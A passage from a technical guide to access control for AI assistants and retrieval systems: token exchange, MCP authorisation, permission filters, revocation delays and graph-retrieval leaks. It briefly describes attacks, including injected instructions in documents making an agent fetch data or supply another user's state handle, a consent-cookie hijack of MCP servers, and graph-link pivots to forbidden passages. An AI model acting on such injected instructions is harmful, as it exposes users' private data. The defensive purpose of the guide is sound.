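The "sub" field names the subject, Mara, and "act" names the actor, the assistant. The actor token is optional, but if the assistant leaves it out, the new token names only Mara, and the search service can't distinguish the assistant from her. In the standard, this is *impersonation*, and the version with both names is *delegation*. The authorisation server determines whether to include the actor, so a developer should check that the new token contains the "act" field.

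Without the check on the assistant's own credentials in step 3, anyone who stole Mara's token could exchange it for tokens to other services. A compromised search service poses a similar risk after the exchange. It can't use its token on the payroll system, which isn't the token's audience, but the standard allows a service to exchange a token it has received for another. The authorisation server therefore needs a rule about which services may request tokens for which others, and that rule should not let the search service request one for payroll.

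A single token can cover several services, but it tends to grant too much access because, as Jones and colleagues point out, every requested scope applies to every requested service. If the assistant needs to read documents and write to the calendar, and asks for both in one token, it also requests permission to write documents and read the calendar. Separate requests avoid this.

An exchange also doesn't permanently link the new token to the old one. If an administrator cancels Mara's original token, the new one keeps working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass on the cancellation. A short lifetime limits the damage, and in one of the standard's examples the new token lasts a minute.

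### What the user and the agent may both do

Once a token names two parties, the search service needs a rule for combining their permissions. The standard leaves such policy to each organisation. The safe rule is to allow only what both may do. If *R*(*u*) is the set of things user *u* may do and *R*(*a*) is the set of things agent *a* may do, the effective rights are

*E*(*u*, *a*) = *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*a*)

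| Action | Mara | Assistant | Mara using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sales targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the redundancy plan | No | Yes | No |
| Read Mara's payslip | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the company calendar | No | No | No |

The redundancy plan is another example of the confused deputy problem. The assistant can read the plan, but the search service refuses the request because Mara can't. Refusing the request for the payslip protects Mara. She can open it herself in the payroll system, but the company has decided not to give the assistant access to that system, so an instruction hidden in a document can't make the assistant fetch it. If the search service required only one of them to have permission, Mara would get the redundancy plan and the assistant would get her payslip.

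A token scope such as "passages:read" permits searching in general but doesn't specify which documents Mara can read. The search service still has to compare her and her groups with each passage's access list.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A company puts an *MCP server* in front of its search service, and a client in the AI application sends the model's tool calls to that server. According to Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026), the protocol launched in November 2024 with no authorisation framework. The first rules came in March 2025, and the latest revision is dated 28 July 2026.

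Authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. For servers that use authorisation over the web, the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires every request to include a token and the server to confirm that it is the token's intended recipient. A server on the user's own machine usually communicates directly with the client and takes its credentials from its environment instead. If that environment contains an administrator's key, the agent again has the access of a powerful service account.

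The protocol forbids the forwarding design, which it calls *token passthrough*. If Mara's MCP server needs to fetch a file from SharePoint, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token issued by the authorisation server that protects SharePoint. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding can bypass traffic limits that depend on the token's audience, leave misleading names in the logs, and let someone with a stolen token use the MCP server as a relay for taking data out.

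A separate token is not enough if the server obtained it without the user's consent. Some MCP servers use one fixed identity to request access to an outside service for all their clients. Suppose Mara approves such a server once, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser to remember her approval. An attacker then registers their own program with the MCP server and sends Mara a link. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, and the attacker's program receives a code that it can exchange for access as Mara. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask Mara to approve each program separately before it contacts the outside service.

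#### Sessions and state handles

MCP's rules on sessions don't conflict with the advice to take Mara's identity from her authenticated session, because "session" means something different in each. Her browser's session cookie proves that she logged in, but an MCP session ID only linked the messages in one exchange between a client and a server. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* explains that the earlier guidance was for servers to store session data under both the session ID and the user's ID from the verified token, so that someone who guessed a session ID still couldn't act as another user.

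The July 2026 revision removed these sessions. A server that needs to keep data between requests now creates a *state handle*, such as a shopping cart ID, and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. The server must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. As with sessions, it should store the data under the verified user's ID and reject the handle if anyone else presents it.

Descope, which sells identity software, thinks the change moved the risk into code that developers seldom examine, because a handle such as a cart number doesn't look like a credential. Handles also pass through the model, so an injected instruction can supply another user's handle, just as it can supply another user's document identifier.

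#### Central control

By default, each employee approves each connection between a client and an MCP server, and an administrator who wants to withdraw access has to find all those approvals. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which builds on token exchange, moves the decision to the company's identity provider. Mara logs in once, and her client asks the identity provider for access to a particular server. If the company's policy allows it, the provider issues a signed statement about her, which the server's authorisation server exchanges for an access token. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

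Older MCP servers may not follow the current rules. For companies with more than a handful of servers, Dhamsania recommends a gateway in front of them that checks identity and permissions in one place. The gateway can reject a call that lacks a valid token for the right audience, even if the server behind it would have accepted it. It can't determine which passages Mara may read without their access lists, so the search service still needs its filter.

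### Tasks that outlast the login

At 4:30 pm, Mara asks an agent for a market report that will take three hours to write, but her access token expires at 5:00. A token that lasts all night would let the agent finish, but anyone who stole it would also have longer to use it.

In OAuth, a program can continue after the user has left by using a *refresh token*, which it keeps private and uses to get new short-lived access tokens. Jones and colleagues note that a token exchange normally produces no refresh token, but they allow one when a program must continue without the user. MCP clients can request a refresh token, though the authorisation server may refuse.

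Each renewal is a chance to check whether Mara still works at the company and belongs to the same groups. If access tokens last ten minutes and the search service reads her groups from them, a change in her groups takes effect within ten minutes of the directory recording it. The agent must also fetch its credential when it makes a call. Dhamsania warns against loading a credential when a server starts and keeping it in memory, where nobody can effectively revoke it.

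Renewal does not affect text the agent has already read. If Mara loses access to the sales files at six, her report may still contain passages from them at half past seven. Code can check her access to the source passages again before delivering the report. If she has lost access to any of them, the agent has to write the report again without those passages.

### Scheduled jobs

A job that runs every Monday at seven has no logged-in user whose identity it can use. It can run on behalf of the user who set it up, under a permission they gave at the time. The authorisation server should record what the user agreed to, for how long, and which job may use the permission. If the user leaves the company, the job should stop. If a developer keeps it running by switching it to a service account, its output can expose far more data than the user was ever allowed to see.

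The other option is to give the job its own identity, with access only to what it needs. For example, a job that summarizes public sales figures each week can have an account that reads only the folder holding those figures. This suits work that belongs to a department, and the job keeps running when staff change. But the people who receive the summary might not be allowed to read its sources, so the job must either check every recipient's permissions or produce a separate summary for each recipient, using that person's permissions.

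Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that MCP's authorisation assumes a person will approve access in a browser, but that more and more calls come from agents running in the cloud for users who aren't present. They plan to create a standard way for servers to recognise these agents and to finish support for *proof of possession*, which requires a program to show that it holds a private key linked to its token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

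### One agent calling another

When Mara's planning agent asks a research agent to look up some figures, the planning agent has to send a token, because Mara's name in the message is not proof of identity. The research agent exchanges that token for one that the search service accepts. The new token still has Mara as its subject, with the research agent as the current actor. The planning agent can appear inside the "act" field as an earlier actor.

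It would be natural to assume that the search service takes the whole chain into account, but the standard forbids this. Jones and colleagues require the service to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when it decides on access. Earlier actors are there as a record. This can widen the planning agent's access:

| Folder | Mara | Planning agent | Research agent | Mara and research agent only | All three |
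|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budgets | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Redundancies | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The company has barred the planning agent from the budgets, but the planning agent can get them by asking the research agent. To prevent this, the authorisation server has to narrow the scope at every exchange, so that after *n* agents the rights are

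*E* = *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*a*₁) ∩ *R*(*a*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*a*ₙ)

The scope is one of the token's main fields, so the search service will enforce it. But scopes need to be specific enough to express the planning agent's limit, such as "sales:read" rather than "passages:read".

Engineers are still working out how to represent these chains. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards don't describe agents acting for users consistently. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) finds no shared rules for preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges. It proposes six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose. Both documents are drafts by individuals, not adopted standards.

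NIST is also at an early stage. In February, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for views on a possible demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October it continued a series on agent identity with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

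### Shared channels

So far we have assumed that only one person reads the answer. Now suppose Mara is in a chat channel with Priya, who belongs to "hr-leads", and Priya asks the assistant what to plan for next quarter. Priya is allowed to read the redundancy plan. If the assistant searches with her permissions and posts its answer in the channel, Mara reads about the job cuts, even though every token was valid and the filter worked correctly.

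The cautious rule is to use only passages that everyone in the channel may read. If *C* is the set of people in the channel and *D*ᵤ is the set of passages that person *u* may read, the assistant may search

*D*_C = the intersection of *D*ᵤ over every *u* in *C*

With Mara and Priya in the channel, the assistant can use the company calendar in its answer. It can't use the redundancy plan, or the sales targets if Priya has no access to them. In a large channel, it may be able to use little beyond what all staff can read. When that makes an answer useless, the assistant can reply to Priya privately, using her permissions. She can then decide what to tell the others, as she could with any file she is allowed to open.

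The list of participants must come from the chat system's records, because the people who have posted may be a small part of the audience. The audience also includes people who join later if the channel lets them read old messages. In a channel that any employee can join, the assistant should therefore use only passages that every employee may read, even if Priya is the only person there when she asks.

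## Recording who may read each passage and keeping the record current

A permission filter needs a record of who may read each passage. A developer can copy that record from SharePoint along with the documents or have the search look it up, but either way the record must reflect every change in permissions.

### From the source's list to the passage

In SharePoint, a file takes its permissions from its folder, the folder from its library and the library from its site, unless an item has its own permissions. According to Microsoft, the SharePoint indexer for Azure AI Search gathers the user and group identifiers at each level and computes one effective list for each file. As with sensitivity labels, the developer must configure the system to copy that list onto every passage.

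Groups can contain other groups. Suppose Priya belongs to "hr-leads" only because she is in "hr-managers", a group inside it. The indexing program could replace "hr-leads" on each passage with the names of its members, but it would then have to update all those passages whenever someone joined or left the group. It is usually better to keep group names on the passages and look up all of Priya's groups, direct and indirect, when she asks a question.

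Pang and colleagues describe how Google's Zanzibar does this quickly for deeply nested groups. It stores *M*(*u*), the groups that user *u* belongs to directly, and *N*(*g*), which is group *g* and every group inside it at any depth. Then

*u* belongs to *g* if *M*(*u*) ∩ *N*(*g*) ≠ ∅

For Priya, *M* is {all-staff, hr-managers} and *N*(hr-leads) is {hr-leads, hr-managers}. Both sets contain "hr-managers", so she belongs to "hr-leads". The drawback is that a single change to a group can require tens of thousands of changes to the stored sets.

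Some permissions are lost when they are copied. The Azure preview doesn't support guests, or sharing links that work for anyone or for the whole organisation. It also accepts at most 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that. Losing an entry that denies access is worse than losing one that grants it, because it exposes the file instead of hiding it. The indexing program should therefore leave out and report any document if it can't read the permission list or represent every restriction in it.

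Under a fail-safe default, a blank access list means nobody may read the document. If developers also use a blank list to mark company-wide documents, a restricted document will look company-wide if its access list fails to copy. Company-wide documents should have an explicit "all-staff" entry instead.

The search needs the same caution. Early previews of Azure's permission feature returned every document if an application sent its own key but no user token. Since Microsoft changed this in November 2025, such queries return only public documents. If Azure can't complete a permission check, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, a retrieval service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, also withholds documents when a check fails, but doesn't return an error. AWS's *Document-level access controls* warns that an expired certificate can therefore leave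 every user with no results. Both designs are safe, but a failure is easier to diagnose when the service returns an error.

### The filter as a set condition

The one-line rule for access lists needs two additions. Some sources have *deny entries*, which exclude a person or group that another entry lets in, and a shared index needs a tenant check. Let *P*(*u*) be the set containing user *u* and all of *u*'s groups. Let *A*(*p*) be the people and groups allowed to read passage *p*, and *X*(*p*) those denied. Then

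*u* may read *p* if tenant(*u*) = tenant(*p*), *P*(*u*) ∩ *A*(*p*) ≠ ∅ and *P*(*u*) ∩ *X*(*p*) = ∅

For Mara, *P* is {Mara, all-staff, sales}. Suppose the firm that runs the assistant keeps several customers' passages in one index:

| Passage | Tenant | Allowed | Denied | May Mara read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales targets | Mara's company | sales | Nobody | Yes |
| Redundancy plan | Mara's company | hr-leads | Nobody | No, none of her groups is allowed |
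| Surprise party for the sales team | Mara's company | all-staff | sales | No, a deny entry applies |
| Holiday calendar | Another customer | all-staff | Nobody | No, the tenant differs |
| Scanned contract | Mara's company | Unknown | Unknown | No, the filter treats unknown as forbidden |

Without the tenant check, Mara would match the other customer's calendar, because both companies have a group named "all-staff". The indexing program should keep the scanned contract out of the index, but if it adds the contract by mistake, the filter still excludes it.

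Azure's built-in filter accepts a document if the user's ID or one of the user's groups matches. The service combines this filter with any others in the query, so a developer whose source has deny entries would need to add a separate filter for them.

### Three places to keep the rule

#### Labels on the passages

The simplest design labels each passage with the groups that are allowed or denied access, so the search can apply the full permission check without consulting another system. But each label is a copy of permissions set elsewhere and must be updated when they change. If a folder holds 2,000 documents of 30 passages each, changing who can read the folder means updating 60,000 passages.

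#### Row-level security

With an extension called pgvector, the database PostgreSQL can store vectors in ordinary tables. The database can then enforce the filter itself through row-level security:

```
ALTER TABLE passages ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY readable ON passages FOR SELECT USING (
  tenant = current_setting('app.tenant')
  AND (allowed && string_to_array(current_setting('app.principals'), ','))
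  AND NOT (denied && string_to_array(current_setting('app.principals'), ','))
);
```

The `&&` operator tests whether two lists overlap. At the start of each request, the server sets `app.tenant` and `app.principals` from the verified principal. If it does not set them, the query fails or returns nothing. A passage whose lists are unknown also stays hidden, because the comparison does not evaluate to true.

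PostgreSQL then applies the rule to every search made through the assistant's database account, even if the developer forgot about permissions. The account must not be an administrator or the table's owner, since PostgreSQL exempts both by default. An agent that can write its own database commands could change "app.principals", so this version suits only programs that send fixed queries.

Another option is to put the rule in the query. In an example from Oso's *The Right Approach to Authorization in RAG*, one query ranks documents by distance, keeps those the user may read and returns the first ten. Oso, which sells permission software, argues that this lets the database optimize all three steps together. However, a query that omits the rule can return documents the user isn't allowed to read.

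Either method works best when the application owns the documents, because the database then holds the original permissions. If the documents come from SharePoint, the database holds copies of their permissions, which can go out of date just as labels can.

#### A separate permission service

Zanzibar stores permissions as short statements that link an object to a user, a group or another object. For the redundancy plan, they might be:

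```
document:redundancy-plan # parent @ folder:hr
folder:hr                # viewer @ group:hr-leads#member
group:hr-leads           # member @ group:hr-managers#member
group:hr-managers        # member @ user:priya
```

Under a general rule, anyone who can view a folder can view the documents in it. To check Priya's access to the plan, the service follows the links from the plan to the folder, then through the two groups to her. No chain of links leads to Mara, so the service refuses her. If an administrator changes who can view the folder, only one statement changes, however many passages the folder contains.

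OpenFGA follows the same design, as does SpiceDB, another open-source system. A search can use such a service in two ways.

*Checking candidates* means that the search returns its best matches and code queries the service to check whether the user may read each one. If Mara may read a share *r* of the matches, finding *k* readable passages takes about *k*/*r* checks on average. Finding three passages takes about 6 checks if she may read half of the matches, but 300 if she may read one in a hundred. OpenFGA recommends fetching two to three times as many candidates as the prompt needs. On average, three times as many is enough only if she may read at least a third of them.

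Pang and colleagues report that Google's search features often need tens to hundreds of permission checks per query. At the busiest times in a sample week, the median Zanzibar check took about 3 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took 20 milliseconds or more. A search that runs 100 checks at once will often wait for a slow one. Hundreds of checks are still practical on a system as fast as Zanzibar, but a small company's service may struggle, especially if each check needs a separate network request.

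In *listing everything readable*, the service first lists every document Mara may read, and the vector search considers only those. Maheshwar's *Securing Knowledge Retrieval using SpiceDB and ReBAC* gives an example in which the list for a user named Kim has two entries, and the query names both. The method works well for someone with access to a few hundred documents. Oso's example of a difficult case is a user with access to 50,000. If each identifier has 36 characters, the list alone adds 1.8 megabytes to every query.

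Maheshwar, who works for the company behind SpiceDB, also withdraws Kim's access to one document and repeats the question. The answer no longer contains facts from that document. In the listing version, this works because the program requests a new list before it searches again. If it had reused the old list, Kim would still have received the document.

Neither method suits a user who may read 50,000 documents out of ten million, because the list of permitted documents is too long and most matches may be forbidden. A large system can combine a permission service with labels. Zanzibar has one function that returns everyone with access to an object and another that streams permission changes as they happen. Google's applications use the first to build search indexes. During a search, filtering by label removes most forbidden passages, and the permission service checks the few about to enter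 the prompt.

### When Mara leaves a group

Suppose Mara moves from sales to marketing, and the assistant's filter relies on a copy of the group memberships that a program refreshes every hour:

| Time | Event | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An administrator removes Mara from "sales" | Still has her in "sales" |
| 10:20 | Mara asks about next quarter | Releases the sales targets, although SharePoint would now refuse to open them |
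| 11:00 | The program copies the new memberships | Removes her from "sales" |
| 11:10 | Mara asks again | Withholds the sales targets |

Withdrawing a permission is called *revocation*. If a program copies permissions at regular intervals, a revocation takes effect after half an interval on average and a full interval at worst, plus the time the copying takes. The answer Mara received at 10:20 also stays in her conversation history unless the company removes it separately.

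Looking up Mara's groups when she asks a question would have closed this gap. Azure AI Search does this, but it still reads each document's access list from the index. If the administrator had instead removed "sales" from the access list on the sales targets, the search would have checked Mara's current groups against an outdated list. A company has to know how quickly changes to group membership and document permissions reach the search system.

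Documentation from three vendors shows how much the delay varies. Microsoft has separate documentation for Azure's SharePoint indexer and the Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors, which bring outside documents into its office assistant. AWS gives a figure for its knowledge base, and Gumloop's *When Do Permission Changes Show Up?* covers Brain, a knowledge store for AI agents.

| Product | When a change to a document's permissions takes effect |
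|---|---|
| Azure AI Search, SharePoint indexer (preview) | For an item with its own permissions, at the next successful run. For inherited permissions, after someone requests a resync |
| Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base, SharePoint | For a revocation, typically within about two minutes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot connectors | Within up to 24 hours |
| Gumloop Brain | At the next sync, typically hourly |

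Azure's exception for inherited permissions is the most serious of these delays, because it has no time limit. Companies commonly manage access by folder. If an administrator removes "sales" from a folder, each file in it keeps its old labels through every later run until someone edits the file, resets it or requests a resync. An old file that nobody edits could stay exposed for years.

The delay figure for Copilot connectors may be out of date. Microsoft's page says the delay occurs because permissions are updated only during a full crawl, a complete pass over the source. But the Microsoft 365 Roadmap entry *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) lists more frequent permission updates as launched.

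Many vendors also promise more generally that their AI tools can access only what each user may already view. OpenAI states this about ChatGPT's company knowledge feature, and Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* makes a similar statement about its assistant, Rovo. A buyer still needs to find out how long a permission keeps working after it is withdrawn.

### The new enemy problem

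In the timeline, Mara saw sales targets that she could have read that morning. An outdated permission does more harm when it applies to new text. Suppose an administrator removes Mara from a document's list at 10:00. At 10:05, Priya confirms that Mara no longer has access, then adds a page about the redundancies. If the index picks up the new page at 10:10 but still has the old list, Mara can read a page that nobody ever meant her to see.

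Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It also arises when somebody removes a reader from a folder and then moves new files in, if the files inherit the folder's old list of readers. Search indexes are prone to it when one program updates text every few minutes and another updates permissions once a day.

Zanzibar prevents the problem with a consistency token that Google calls a *zookie*:

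1. Before an application saves Priya's page, it asks Zanzibar whether she may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from its latest data and returns a zookie, which encodes the current time.
2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When Mara tries to read that version, the application sends the zookie with its permission check.
4. Zanzibar answers from permission data at least as recent as the zookie.

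If *T* stands for the time of each event, then

*T*(removal) < *T*(zookie) ≤ *T*(permission data used in the check)

so the check has to take Mara's removal into account. Always using the latest data would also work, but Google keeps copies of its permissions around the world, and consulting the newest one can mean waiting for a distant data centre. With zookies, most checks can use a nearby copy. Checks with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones.

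Even with a zookie, a revocation may not apply immediately to text that existed before it. That text's zookie also predates the revocation, so Zanzibar may answer from slightly outdated data. An application that needs a particular revocation to apply at once can send the zookie it received when it recorded that revocation.

A company without Zanzibar can get much of the same protection by having its indexing program read a document's text before its permissions. If the text includes Priya's page, the program read it after 10:05, so the permission list it reads next already excludes Mara. If the program read the permissions first, it could pair the 9:59 list, which still includes Mara, with the new page it reads at 10:06. The program should also save the text and the list together, so that a search never finds one without the other. This method works only if the source returns its current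 permissions, and it covers group memberships only if the server looks those up separately.

### A last check against the source

The search can also check current permissions in the source system. AWS's knowledge base first filters documents using the permissions from its last crawl, then checks the user's current access to each remaining document in SharePoint. In Mara's timeline, the sales targets would pass the filter at 10:20 because of the old group membership, but the SharePoint check would exclude them before they reached the prompt.

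The delay of about two minutes remains because the service doesn't register every change immediately. The live check also can't add a document that Mara gained access to this morning, because the filter has already excluded it. It can only remove documents she has lost access to.

AWS states that the feature is not a security boundary on its own, because the service can't verify the user email address that the application sends. The application must take that address from an authenticated session.

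A live check on a document doesn't confirm that the passage is still in it. Suppose HR accidentally includes a paragraph about redundancies in an all-staff memo and deletes it ten minutes later. Mara is allowed to read the memo, so SharePoint approves her access, but the index may still contain the deleted paragraph. The check should also compare the document's current version with the indexed version, and discard the passage if they differ.

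For companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules, Microsoft recommends searching SharePoint directly instead of keeping a copy of its permissions. This avoids most of these problems, but the assistant then depends on SharePoint's search.

### Summaries of several documents

Some systems have a model summarise documents in advance and store the summaries as passages. A summary has no access list at the source, so code has to give it one. Any sentence in it may depend on any document in the model's prompt, so only people who may read all the documents should be able to read the summary. If *R*(*d*) is the set of people who may read document *d*, then

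*R*(summary) ⊆ *R*(*d*₁) ∩ *R*(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*d*ₙ)

A summary of the company calendar, the sales targets and the redundancy plan should be readable only by people who belong to both "sales" and "hr-leads". Code can't find these people by comparing the group names on the documents' access lists, because {sales} and {hr-leads} have no name in common even if somebody belongs to both groups. A more accurate method is to store the identifiers of the source documents with the summary and require the permission filter to pass for every one. Later changes to any source's permissions then also apply to the summary.

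A digest of 200 documents may end up with no permitted readers, because there may be nobody who is allowed to read all 200. It is more useful to group documents that have the same readers and summarise each group. The head of HR may also decide to publish a summary of a redundancy plan to all staff. That summary is a new document with its own access list. Someone with authority over the plan should make that decision, not the program that writes summaries.

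### Knowledge graphs

A *knowledge graph* records people, projects and other things as nodes, with links between related ones. In some retrieval systems, passages are nodes too, and each links to the things it mentions. These systems find a few passages by vector search, then follow their links to gather related material.

Suppose the redundancy plan is titled "Project Elm", and the company calendar lists a Project Elm meeting. Mara's search correctly returns the calendar and leaves out the plan. The system then follows links from the calendar to the node for Project Elm and on to the redundancy plan, because the permission filter was applied to the search but not to the links.

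Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured this on three collections. The table shows results for ordinary questions, with no attempt at an attack:

| Collection | Leaks with vector search only | Leaks with graph links | Forbidden items per question with graph links | Leaks after a permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented company documents | 0% | 95.4% | 16.0 | 0% |
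| 50,000 Enron emails | 0% | 69.5% | 7.1 | 0% |
| 887 sections of US company filings | 0% | 8.5% | 0.4 | 0% |

Every leak took two steps, from a permitted passage to a shared node and on to a forbidden passage. When Thornton removed the deliberately shared names from the invented documents, 93% of test questions still caused leaks, because the software had also made nodes out of dates, sums of money and other common terms.

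These percentages measure leaks against permissions that Thornton assigned, not real breaches. He used departments and keywords for the Enron emails and treated industries as separate tenants for the public filings. The 0% after the check shows only that the code works when the labels are right, because the check removes items by the same labels that define a leak.

Thornton calls the defence "per-hop authorization", but the tested version follows every link first and removes forbidden items at the end. It also removes every node that isn't a passage, because those nodes have no tenant to match the user's. This cut the permitted material from 94 items per question to 56 in the invented collection.

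Code should check each node before following its links. Thornton considers checking at the end equally secure, since neither method puts a forbidden item in the prompt, but forbidden passages can still influence which permitted ones Mara receives, as they can when an agent reads the redundancy plan before its second search. Forbidden items can also use up the limit on how many items the system gathers, which was 100 in the main tests.

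The nodes that link passages also need permissions. Thornton didn't count these nodes as leaks, but the one for Project Elm might include the description "redundancy programme led by Priya". Liu, Zhang and Wang found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that graph retrieval may leak less of the original text but is significantly more vulnerable to the extraction of entities and their relationships.

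Thornton suggests labelling each node with all the tenants whose documents mention it, and letting a user pass through it if their own tenant is among them. That would still expose a description drawn from another tenant's documents. A safer design stores each fact separately, with a link to the passage that states it, and shows Mara only the facts from passages she may read. She would learn from the calendar that Project Elm has a meeting, but nothing about its purpose. If a model has merged several passages into one description, Mara may see it only if she may read all of them, as with summaries.

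## Applying permissions before, during or after the search

Once each passage has a current list of readers, code can apply the lists before the search picks the nearest passages, while it picks them, or afterwards. All three methods can keep forbidden text from the model. They differ in how many useful passages Mara receives, how long she waits, and whether she can infer anything from gaps in her results about passages she may not read.

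### Post-filtering and the prompt

*Pre-filtering* limits the search to passages the user is allowed to read before it picks the nearest ones. With *post-filtering*, the search picks the nearest passages from the whole index, and code removes the forbidden ones before assembling the prompt, so the model never receives them. Checking the finished answer is a different and much weaker design, because the model has already received the forbidden text by then.

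The filter has to run before any language model reads the candidates, including a model that only sorts them by relevance. If that model compares all the candidates in one prompt, a forbidden passage can change the order of the permitted ones, and therefore which of them Mara's answer uses.

Engineers also use "pre-filtering" inconsistently, as Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*. They use it to mean that code first marks every passage in the index as allowed or not, then uses the marks to guide the search. With *runtime filtering*, code checks a passage's permission only when the search reaches it, which saves work if the rule is slow to evaluate.

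### How many readable passages survive

Post-filtering is easy to add to an existing search, but it can leave Mara with very little. Let *r* be the share of passages she may read and *k* the number the search returns. If each result has the same independent chance *r* of being readable, then

expected readable results = *k* × *r*, and the chance of none = (1 − *r*)ᵏ

If a user may read 5% of the passages and the search returns ten before permissions are applied, she will get an average of 0.5 readable results, with a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of getting none. To average ten readable results, the search must fetch 10/0.05 = 200 candidates, and even then she would get fewer than ten about 45% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least ten, it must fetch a little over 300.

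The independence assumption often fails because permissions tend to follow subjects. Mara can read most of what the company has written about sales targets and almost nothing about redundancies. The useful figure is therefore the readable share among the passages near her question. If she may read 5% of the whole index, it might vary like this:

| Mara's question | Readable share nearby | Expected readable results in ten | Chance of none | Candidates for an expected ten |
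|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter's sales targets | 60% | 6 | 0.01% | 17 |
| Train travel | 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| Redundancies | 0.5% | 0.05 | 95% | 2,000 |

Passages from one document also share an access list and tend to cover similar topics, so the results a user is allowed to read often come in groups. If passages from a 30-page contract fill all ten places, Mara gets either ten results or none.

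Amanbayev and colleagues measure the effect of subject by comparing the local share *ℓ* with the overall share *r*:

*ρ* = (*ℓ* − *r*) / (*ℓ* + *r*)

The questions in the table score 0.85, 0 and −0.82. In tests on three search systems, questions with low scores consistently got worse results. The average score was close to zero, but the tests filtered films by rating and reviews by number of votes, which have little to do with what the text is about. Access to an HR folder is closely tied to the subject of its documents, and the researchers warn that their conclusions may not carry over to such cases.

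*Revisiting Filtered ANN Benchmarks* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the *over-fetch factor* as the number of candidates a search must examine, in order of similarity, to find *k* that pass the filter. In Mara's original search, the redundancy plan ranked first, followed by three passages she was allowed to read, so for *k* = 3 the factor was 4. The researchers sorted 10,000 test questions by the share of the whole index that passed each question's filter, and found that this share did not reliably predict which questions were hard.

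A fixed multiplier, such as the two to three times that OpenFGA recommends, will therefore work for only some of Mara's questions. In the worst case, everything she is allowed to read is far from her question, and the search has to go through nearly the whole index.

### What a short result reveals

Post-filtering with a fixed *k* also leaks a little information, even though no forbidden text reaches the model. Let *N*ₖ(*q*, *S*) be the *k* passages in a set *S* that are nearest to the question *q*. As before, *D* is the whole index and *D*ᵤ the part that user *u* may read. With an exact search, the two methods return

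pre-filtering: *N*ₖ(*q*, *D*ᵤ)

post-filtering: *N*ₖ(*q*, *D*) ∩ *D*ᵤ

If a readable passage is among the *k* nearest of all passages, it is also among the *k* nearest readable ones. Post-filtering therefore returns only the top of the list that pre-filtering would return. In Mara's search with *k* = 3, post-filtering returns the sales targets and the company calendar but not the parking rules, because the redundancy plan, which she can't read, took one of the three places.

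Missing the parking rules matters little, but Mara can learn about restricted documents from the gap in her results. A vector search with no minimum similarity always returns *k* passages if the index holds that many, however poor the match. Each missing result therefore means that one of the *k* nearest passages is forbidden. As with refusals, Mara can compare the results for different departments and guess where restricted documents exist.

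With a minimum similarity, an empty result could mean either that nothing matched well or that the program removed every match. But the minimum doesn't restore readable passages that forbidden ones pushed out of the top *k*. The program also shouldn't tell Mara or the model how many results it removed, for example with a note such as "8 results hidden".

The gap closes if the search continues until it has *k* readable passages or reaches the end of the index. Oso describes a program that fetches ten results, discards eight, fetches the next ten and so on. It might go through hundreds or thousands of results this way, and each round adds another search and more network traffic. If developers limit the number of rounds to avoid this, the leak returns whenever the program reaches the limit. It is safer to switch to an exact search of the readable passages when too few results pass the permission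 check.

Pre-filtering with an exact search avoids the problem because forbidden passages don't affect which results it returns. Keyword search needs more care, since its scores can depend on word counts from the whole index.

### Finding neighbours on a graph

An exact search compares the question with every passage. With a million passages and vectors of 768 numbers, that takes 768 million multiplications per question. Large systems usually accept approximate results to save time. Many use the HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) method from *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (2016).

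HNSW makes each passage a point in a graph and links it to others with similar vectors. The bottom layer contains every passage. Each layer above contains a smaller random selection, so its links cover longer distances. A search works like a journey that starts on motorways and ends on side streets:

1. The search starts at a fixed point in the top layer.
2. It moves to whichever linked point is closest to the question, and repeats this until no link leads closer.
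3. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same point.
4. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and follows their links to look for better ones.
5. It stops when the closest unexplored candidate is farther away than everything on a full list, and returns the best *k*.

The length of the candidate list, usually called *ef*, determines how thorough the search is. A longer list takes more time and misses less.

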